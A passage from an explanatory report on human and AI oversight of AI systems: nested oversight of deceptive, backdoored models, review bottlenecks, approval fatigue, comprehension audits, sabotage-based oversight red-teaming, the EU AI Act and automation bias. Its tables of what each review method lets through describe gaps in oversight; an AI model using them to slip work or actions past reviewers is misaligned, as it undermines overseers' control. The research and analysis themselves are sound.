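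These figures already assume that the overseer gets help from a chain of models. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose skill in the game rises point for point with general ability and neither role has an advantage. Covering 400 points in one step succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 5.8% together, so splitting the gap lowers the chance of success.

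If the game gives the overseer an advantage worth 600 points, a single step succeeds 76% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 91% of the time and both succeed 83% of the time. A chain can extend oversight that already works across a small gap in ability to a larger one, but it can't make oversight work in a game where the overseer starts at a disadvantage. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for games that favour the overseer and in which gains in general ability help the overseer more than the system it watches.

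The estimates come from lines fitted to the results of AI models that researchers told to deceive or to detect deception. They are not forecasts for a company's actual safeguards. The inserted backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to humans, so a person might do better at that game than the AI overseers did. The general pattern is more credible than any single percentage because it follows from multiplying the risks along the chain.

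### AI models in place of human judges

Most of these experiments had no human judges. Kenton and colleagues used an AI judge, Engels and colleagues used AI models in every role, Anthropic's agents studied supervision by a weak model, and Yin and colleagues derived their specialists' verdicts from an answer key. Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researchers founded to combine human and AI judgement, considers this a general weakness of the field. Its founders say researchers replace human judges with AI models partly because the models are cheaper and faster, and partly because many researchers expect people's role to shrink anyway. Sampura has an initial grant of $11 million and plans to spend its first six months building better judges, including combinations of people and AI.

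The founders have an obvious interest in the complaint, but the trial by Carro and colleagues supports it. Debate improved people's judgement, but its effect on AI judges varied from a gain for GPT-5.2 to a large loss for Gemma. A laboratory that tested debate on Claude Sonnet 4 instead of people to save money might have dropped a method that helps people. The opposite error is also possible, because a procedure that protects an AI judge may fail with people if it depends on reading every word of a long transcript with equal care.

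Group decisions among AI judges are also a poor guide to how human groups decide. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of one model discuss a debate, outnumbered judges gave in 16.5% of the time when they were right and only 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In groups of different models, outnumbered judges gave in less often when they were right (11.1%) than when they were wrong (27.8%). Copies of a model can't provide the independent judgement that makes a group of people more reliable than one person.

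Developers often use AI judges in training, though, so an AI judge in an experiment need not be a stand-in for a person. Kenton and colleagues collected eight verdicts on every attempt at every problem, which no group of human raters could have done at that speed. Their result applies directly to developers who train with AI feedback, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that people can oversee a stronger model.

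Testing with people also takes less work than it may seem. Carro and colleagues needed more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges to explore many variations, but only 507 people to discover that human judges responded differently. Researchers could keep using AI judges to narrow down possibilities, as long as they include some people early enough to notice when AI judges are ruling out the wrong ones.

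## What happens when agents work faster than people can review?

People are well able to judge much of what AI agents produce, but it arrives faster than they can read it. Speeding up the agents further then does little to shorten the whole job, because most of the remaining time is spent on review.

### How review limits the pace

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 20 of them for human review, and agents do the other 80 hours of work 50 times faster. The job then takes 20 + 80/50 = 21.6 hours, so it is about 4.6 times faster. This is an application of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it speeds up:

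overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

where h is the share of the original time that still needs a person and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. Because the 20 hours of review remain, the job can never become more than 5 times faster. Doubling the agents' speed again would save less than an hour, while halving the review would save ten.

Running several agents at once doesn't raise this limit if one person checks everything. Each job still takes 20 hours of her time, so she can finish at most five in the time that one used to take. Review may also take longer, because she has to work out things she would have known if she had done the work herself. With 30 hours of review instead of 20, the job would be only about 3.2 times faster.

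Amdahl's law leaves out the time that work spends waiting while the reviewer is busy with something else. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, the time each one takes varies randomly around an average, and the average time from request to answer is

1 / (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour).

The table is for a reviewer who needs five minutes per request on average and can therefore handle 12 an hour.

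| Requests per hour | Share of her time spent reviewing | Average time to an answer | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 23 |

At 12 requests an hour or more, the queue keeps growing. Delays become long well below that rate, so a company that tries to keep its reviewers fully occupied will leave its agents waiting.

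Small changes make a large difference when the reviewer is this busy. If an automatic rule settled 1.5 of the 11.5 requests that arrive each hour, the average wait would fall from two hours to half an hour. If the reviewer instead spent four minutes on each request rather than five, she could handle 15 an hour, and the wait would fall to about 17 minutes. A manager who looked only at waiting times would see a great improvement but not what she missed by reviewing each request more quickly.

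### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Anthropic's engineers each saved about five times as many code changes in mid-2026 as at the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*.

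Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. If all that waiting were for necessary review, then by Amdahl's law, infinitely fast agents would make a session only 1.25 times faster, while immediate human answers would make it five times faster.

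The 80% figure can't support that conclusion. Elapsed time presumably includes hours when the employee is in a meeting or asleep. The figure also doesn't distinguish between a session that waits because the employee is reading the agent's work carefully and one that waits because she is busy with four other agents. Idle agents need not be a loss either, since a waiting agent uses little computing power. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

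The time people would need to read what their agents write is a better indication of the volume limit. Hochstein gives the study's estimates for reading one person's weekly agent output at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9% of their agents' output for that week.

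Much of this text may not need a reader, which would make the estimate too high. But the estimate also covers only reading, and checking is much slower. Google DeepMind's raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. At 20 words a sentence, that is 500 words an hour instead of 15,000, so checking one marketing employee's weekly output would take 360 hours instead of 12.

Employees have responded by managing their agents more actively, which the study calls *meta-work*. This includes writing instructions for groups of agents, having one agent check another, and building an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much of the working day meta-work takes. The increase is also hard to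 interpret, since an hour spent building a request-sorting agent may save many hours later.

The agents are bad at showing which requests are urgent. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compares them to children, because a child who wants a juice box opened can sound just as alarmed as one who has cut a finger. Clearer signals would get urgent requests answered much sooner. Suppose 11.5 requests an hour arrive in the queue above and one in ten is urgent. If the agents marked the urgent ones and the reviewer interrupted other reviews to handle them, she would answer them in under six minutes on average instead of two hours. The others would wait only about 13 minutes longer.

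The study describes a company that sells the agents and where staff feel pressure to use them for everything. Few other workplaces are likely to have as much agent output per person yet. The study also measures how much attention the agents require, but includes little about what happens to the quality of review.

### What reviewers did when their load doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. None of the researchers worked for the company.

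The average active developer submitted about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. One study compared developers' output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose use hadn't changed. The main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure, with the rest of the increase coming from trends that affected everyone. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

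In total, the company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also commented less. They left a written comment on about 39% of all pull requests at first and on about 21% later. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests that developers used to submit:

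| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but mainly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for careful review and to handle the extra load with quick approvals. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add, especially if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the faults.

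The company therefore avoided the limit in Amdahl's law by reducing the human share of the work. It is hard to tell whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (*reverts*) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

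He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain. Reverts are a particularly weak measure when fewer people read the code, because a team undoes a change only after someone notices that it is bad.

Review speed is just as ambiguous. At this company, pull requests with an AI label took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. In open-source projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, and suggests that agents may have received narrower tasks. A less reassuring possibility is that their work was reviewed less closely. In the open-source sample of *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests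 that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review, and those from contributors with no ownership of the code received less scrutiny than those from core members. Bodkin and colleagues also find that in leading open-source AI projects, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code as output increased.

### From approving to interrupting

People who work directly with an agent can't ignore its requests for approval, because it stops until they reply. Many turn the requests off instead. Anthropic studied this in February 2026, using records of how people supervised Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience.

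The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. Users can tell the agent what to do differently when they interrupt it, just as they can when they reject a plan.

This reading is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed a setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and more cautious users may have quit earlier. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users stopped the turns that most needed stopping. Users have to be watching to interrupt at the right moment, which is easy in the median turn of about 45 seconds. But the longest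 turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen that long.

Users turn off prompts partly because of what Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The company's published figures suggest that most of these clicks provide little information. Information theory measures how unpredictable an answer is in *bits*, with a fair coin toss worth one bit. If users approve 97% of permission prompts, the average answer carries about 0.19 bits. If they reject 39% of plans, the average answer to a plan carries about 0.96 bits, five times as much, even before they explain what is wrong. Bits don't measure importance, though, and one refusal that saves a database may be worth more than many corrections to plans.

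Showing people fewer prompts could also improve their answers to the ones that remain. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% later. Suppose the number of prompts fully explains this drop, and a filter approves enough harmless commands to keep people at the 17% rate. Even if the filter also wrongly approved 70% of the dangerous commands, people would still block about 5% of all dangerous commands (0.3 × 17% ≈ 5%), the same share as they block late in a session without the filter. But testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts is no substitute for a better safeguard.

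### What each response saves and what it lets through

Companies have several ways to reduce the number of things people must review. Each fails in a different place.

| Response | What it saves | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approving plans instead of single actions | Most interruptions | Harmful steps that the plan doesn't mention |
| Limits set in advance | All questions about actions within the limits | Bad work that stays within the limits |
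| Automated review | Most of the reading it replaces | Mistakes that the AI reviewer shares with the AI author |
| Checking a random sample | All reading outside the sample | Faults outside the sample |
| Comprehension audits | Line-by-line reading by the auditors | Errors that people can explain but haven't recognised, and work that nobody audits |

Having people approve plans instead of individual commands uses their time where their answers are least predictable. Suppose one person supervises ten agents, each of which submits one plan an hour that takes her five minutes to judge. That fills 50 minutes of every hour. In the remaining ten minutes, she could approve six commands per agent at ten seconds each, if she took no breaks. An agent can run that many commands in a minute, so she can't review both the plans and every command. However, a good plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will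 follow it.

Limits set in advance can protect against the steps she no longer sees. A *sandbox*, for example, isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer so that they can't do damage there. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure every new capability. Switching off all permission checks takes no effort but is unsafe in most situations. Each capability has to be configured only once, however many actions the agent takes with it, so sandboxing scales much better than permission prompts. But a sandbox gives the agent no information about what the user wants, so the agent can still spend the night building the wrong program.

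Automated review examines the work itself, and companies seem to be adopting it faster than any other response. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says staff now have little choice but to ask another copy of the model to read what the first one produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or two generations of models ago. AI reviewers can read everything, but they may share the mistakes of the model that did the work. As with any AI judge, comparing their judgements with human ones on a random sample shows how lenient they are.

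Reviewing a fixed-size sample takes the same time however much the agents produce, but sampling works better for finished work than for actions. If a reviewer finds a flaw in a sample of merged code, the team can look for similar flaws and repair them. Discovering that an agent deleted a customer's records last week may help the team prevent future deletions, but it doesn't restore the records. Irreversible actions therefore need a limit or an approval before the agent takes them.

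### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI laboratories, using sampling to check people's understanding. They start from the view that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless.

The auditors would be outside experts who work inside the laboratory for months and follow its projects. They would choose a *contribution*, such as a change to how the company trains its models. A single contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs. The auditors would study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting on too little notice for them to catch up on what they never understood. In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the contributors would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI tools to find and display material,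 but not to analyse it or answer questions.

At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no one has to know everything. The auditors expect thorough knowledge of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and reasonable familiarity with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain the inner workings of an AI model beyond what the field understands. The audits therefore deal mainly with the volume limit and leave open what to do about systems that no expert can explain.

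If the contributors fail, the company has to stop development and every release that depends on the contribution until they can show that they understand it. Missing a meeting has the same effect until it is held. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. Contributors can appeal, and a failure shouldn't count against them in performance reviews. When an expert leaves, colleagues who keep building on her work get a limited time to learn it, perhaps two months for an important system.

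To calculate how many audits a company needs, Bodkin and colleagues assume that auditors choose contributions at random and that failures are independent. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. The table gives the number of audits needed.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
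|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would take at most about 26 hours of meetings, plus the auditors' preparation, while reading one week of a single Anthropic engineer's agent output would take 424 hours. If only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits would have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure. The auditors would then have to look for warning signs, such as large changes with few human comments. Finding one failure also doesn't fix the others, so the benefit depends on what the company does next.

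Much of the benefit would have to come from people preparing for audits that never happen. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. If researchers respond similarly, they will spend time understanding work they would otherwise have approved with little scrutiny, and development will slow. The audits are meant to encourage this closer attention, but the time it takes means they remove less of the bottleneck than one would expect from the 26 hours. In terms of Amdahl's law, the audits set a minimum for the human share of the work.

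Whether this is worth the delay depends on what people's understanding contributes. A classifier that understands nothing in the human sense blocks dangerous commands better than people who read each one. Understanding matters more when people have to decide which results to trust or what to build next, because someone who can't explain an experiment has little basis for choosing the next one. But it doesn't guarantee that the work is right, since a team can clearly and completely explain a design that has a serious flaw.

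### Measuring whether review keeps pace

The most direct measure of oversight burden is the hours that careful review would take divided by the hours that reviewers have. Calculating it requires knowing how long a careful review takes when nobody is in a hurry. If a company uses its current average review time instead, reviewers who rush will seem to have plenty of capacity. Under the queueing formula, waits become long well below full capacity, so a ratio of 95% is already a warning.

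The company should also track how much of the output people review, and how thoroughly. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for both alongside any target for output, deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and recording which code people no longer read. At the company they studied, the official measure was the number of merged pull requests, which did not reflect the shift from human to automated review.

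Waiting times belong on the list too, but they aren't enough on their own, because they fall both when a company hires more reviewers and when the existing ones stop reading. A high approval rate may mean that the agents do good work or that nobody is checking it. Intervention rates have the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish information about interventions, but Bodkin and colleagues object that it doesn't separate people who understood the code from people who only saw it fail and told the agent to try again.

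A company can tell these cases apart by planting faults, because it then knows what reviewers should have found. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults, their catch rate is about 80%, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. Comparing catch rates on busy and quiet days would show how much the extra load reduces reviewers' attention. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, called *oversight red-teaming*, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its oversight detects the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests automated systems. The test at Anthropic shows that the method also works for people, although planted faults can only represent the kinds of fault that somebody thought of.

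Real faults fill part of that gap. Chan and colleagues also suggest going back over known defects to check how serious each was, how long it took to find and how much human and automated review the work had received. If serious defects start to take longer to find, review is probably falling behind. This evidence comes late, since a company can't study a defect until someone has found it.

These measures slow an agent down only if somebody has decided what should happen at a given value. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its own figures would lead to limits. A simple rule would be to find the workload at which reviewers begin to miss noticeably more planted faults, and to let agents submit no more than that for human review. The company could still produce more, but it would have to label the rest as work that no person had checked.

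## Does requiring a human reviewer make decisions better?

A software company can decide how much of its AI agents' code people must read. In the European Union, employers that use AI to rank job applicants and banks that use it to score borrowers will have less freedom, because the AI Act classes such uses as high-risk and requires that people be able to oversee them effectively.

### What the law requires

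The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company that supplies a high-risk system (the *provider*) must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking
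- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system (the *deployer*) has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires a person to look at every decision, except that Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police, border control and asylum. In all other cases, the wording allows either case-by-case review or a supervisor who watches for anomalies and can halt the system.

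Having a person sign off on decisions doesn't necessarily exempt a system from these rules. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance looks at how much a system actually influences a decision. A tool that ranks applicants can therefore be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the choice.

The duty does not apply yet because amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will cover a system already on the market by those dates only if its design later changes significantly, and are stricter for systems that public authorities use.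 The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also softened a general training duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures that support such understanding.

The delay is partly because technical standards are late, and standards for human oversight will be hard to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises her own automation bias. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that meeting a standard only creates a presumption of compliance, so in a dispute a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

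### Do reviewers catch the errors?

A reviewer raises accuracy only if she corrects more wrong decisions than she spoils right ones. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and she corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share w of its right decisions, then

change in accuracy = e × c − (1 − e) × w.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases. A reviewer who corrects 30% of its errors raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. If she also overturns 2% of its right decisions, she lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, for a net loss of 0.4 points. To break even, she could overturn no more than about 1.6% of the right decisions. If the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, the limit would be about 0.3%.

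Ben Green looked for evidence that reviewers meet this kind of test. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, and others require that officials keep their discretion. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because a person is supposed to catch the faults. He proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies, which would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it. The public would then review the proposal.

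Some of the clearest evidence on automation bias comes from mammography. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system. Dratsch and colleagues, who ran it, made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. They published these results in 2023:

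| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show how the same radiologists would have done on those cases without suggestions, so it is unclear how many errors the suggestions caused.

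Studies with language models find similar effects, even among people trained to expect them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the group with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors reduced scores on the affected cases by about 23 points. The trial was small, but it is directly relevant to Article 14, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. These physicians had been taught about the problem and still followed bad advice, much as Google DeepMind's fact-checkers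 did.

Explanations don't reliably help either. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Reviewers do better when they have information besides the AI's output. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff at an American child-welfare hotline whose risk-scoring tool had sometimes shown wrong scores because of a technical fault. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool. They had also heard the caller's account, so they could notice when a score made no sense. The emergency physicians had the same advantage over the bleeding score.

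A reviewer also doesn't automatically protect people from discrimination. The EDPS describes field experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that wasn't. They showed no preference for the fair recommendations and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

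### Losing the skill that oversight needs

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The machine may decide faster than the operator can follow, or use more information than the operator can take in. The operator can then judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

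Bainbridge cited experiments suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain *vigilance*, the ability to keep looking out for rare events, for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A person whose vigilance has lapsed may not notice an event at all, which differs from automation bias, where the person sees the machine's suggestion and trusts it too much. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reliable system makes both more likely, because it is rational to attend to something else when nothing ever seems to go wrong.

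Bainbridge also argues that operators who no longer do the work by hand get worse at it and have a weaker sense of what the process is doing at any moment. They must still take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in unusual conditions that demand more skill than ordinary work. The first generation of overseers can rely on skills from before automation that their successors may never have learned.

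*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) suggests that the decline can be quick. The study looked at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. After the introduction, they used the AI for some examinations and worked without it for others. The study compared how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it.

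| | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |

The difference is six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to point out polyps and searched less carefully when it was off.

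However, nobody assigned patients at random to the period before or after, so something else may have changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have worked faster. The detection rate with AI was about 25%, also below the earlier 28.4%. If lost skill were the whole explanation, one would expect the AI to make up for it. The lower rate in both groups could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors were short of time. Three months is also very little time to forget a skill, so a change in habits of attention seems more likely than a loss of knowledge. A stronger test would assign some doctors to work with AI and others without it for a year, and then compare how well both groups perform without it.

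### Does overseeing agents wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, summarising it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's plan, judging whether each step is safe and approving actions. The agent's text arrives faster than she can read it, so she takes shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also felt distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults harder to find.

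Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that would make human oversight less informative. Companies use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. A tired reviewer approves fluent, confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, the next system will produce more such summaries, and reviewers will be even less likely to read carefully. Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that training on ratings can make errors more convincing. Mitchell and colleagues add that the raters may be getting worse at the same time. They present the loop as a possibility and haven't measured it in a deployed system.

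Much of their evidence for the decline itself is indirect, such as developers' own reports of boredom and a small study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help differs from checking an agent's work. A direct test would be to follow the same overseers for several months and count how many planted errors they catch at the start and end.

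Their remedies require action from both developers and employers. Developers could ask a reviewer to record her own view before she sees the agent's, and at high-stakes moments ask her a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" They could group related actions so that she judges a complete piece of work. They could also offer her several options instead of one to accept or reject. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, this would turn trivial monitoring into a real query. Sterz and colleagues describe a statistical version of this idea, in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people's decisions were more accurate when the system limited their choice this way.

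Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also plant known errors and give a reviewer a rest or more training if she misses them. These measures still work when the reviewer's judgement is slipping and she hasn't noticed. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how quickly reviewers approve, or how often they disagree, is workplace surveillance that a manager could use against them. Reviewers who know that their disagreement rate counts may also start to disagree for show.

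Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn the harder task. Other critics expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that reading them takes the same attention that users are running out of. They add that a better interface alone can't fully make up for fatigue in long sessions or for a user's inability to oversee the system.

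### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If the AI's suggestion biases a reviewer, one remedy is to hide it until she has decided. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two related designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide first and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. With all three designs, people were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than when they received a suggestion and an explanation straight away. They still followed some, however, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced the problem most. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't.

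A year later, Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback to deciding first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. People may defend an answer they have already committed to, so deciding first can make them trust the AI less but rely too much on their own judgment.

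Whether that improves decisions depends on which is more accurate, the reviewer or the AI. Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time on her own. She adopts the AI's answer in 90% of cases, or 80% if she decides before seeing it, and uses her own answer in the rest. The table assumes that she can't tell when the AI is wrong.

| AI's accuracy on these cases | She sees the AI's answer first | She decides first |
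|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 87% |
| 60% | 61.5% | 63% |

Deciding first therefore suits the uncertain cases that a routing rule sends to people, but does slight harm in cases the AI handles well.

The radiologists in *Who Goes First?* took no longer when they had to decide first, probably because they had to read the X-ray anyway. Deciding first adds much more time where the AI was supposed to save people that work. If checking an AI's draft decision takes 4 minutes and reaching an independent one takes 12, deciding first triples the time. An organisation could instead require reviewers to decide first in a random tenth of cases, which would raise the average from 4 minutes to 4.8. The reviewer would then keep practising the whole task. Her independent answers would also show how often she and the AI disagree when it hasn't influenced her, which routine approvals don't show.

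### Reasons for a reviewer that don't depend on accuracy

Someone denied a benefit or a job by an algorithm may want to deal with a person, even if that person is no more accurate. Where EU data protection law allows fully automated decisions with serious effects, it usually gives people the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The AI Act adds a duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them.

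A hearing can also supply facts missing from the data. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent them debt notices. It often spread a year's earnings evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could seem to have earned money while claiming. A short conversation would have corrected this mistake. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because managers set targets for the number of notices.

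The power to stop a system is valuable even when the supervisor who holds it is worse than the AI at individual decisions. She might notice that the AI has suddenly begun to refuse everyone from one town, and halt it. Average accuracy is a poor measure of such rare failures, which can affect thousands of people at once. To catch them, she needs the authority to stop the system and some view of the overall pattern, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time doesn't have.

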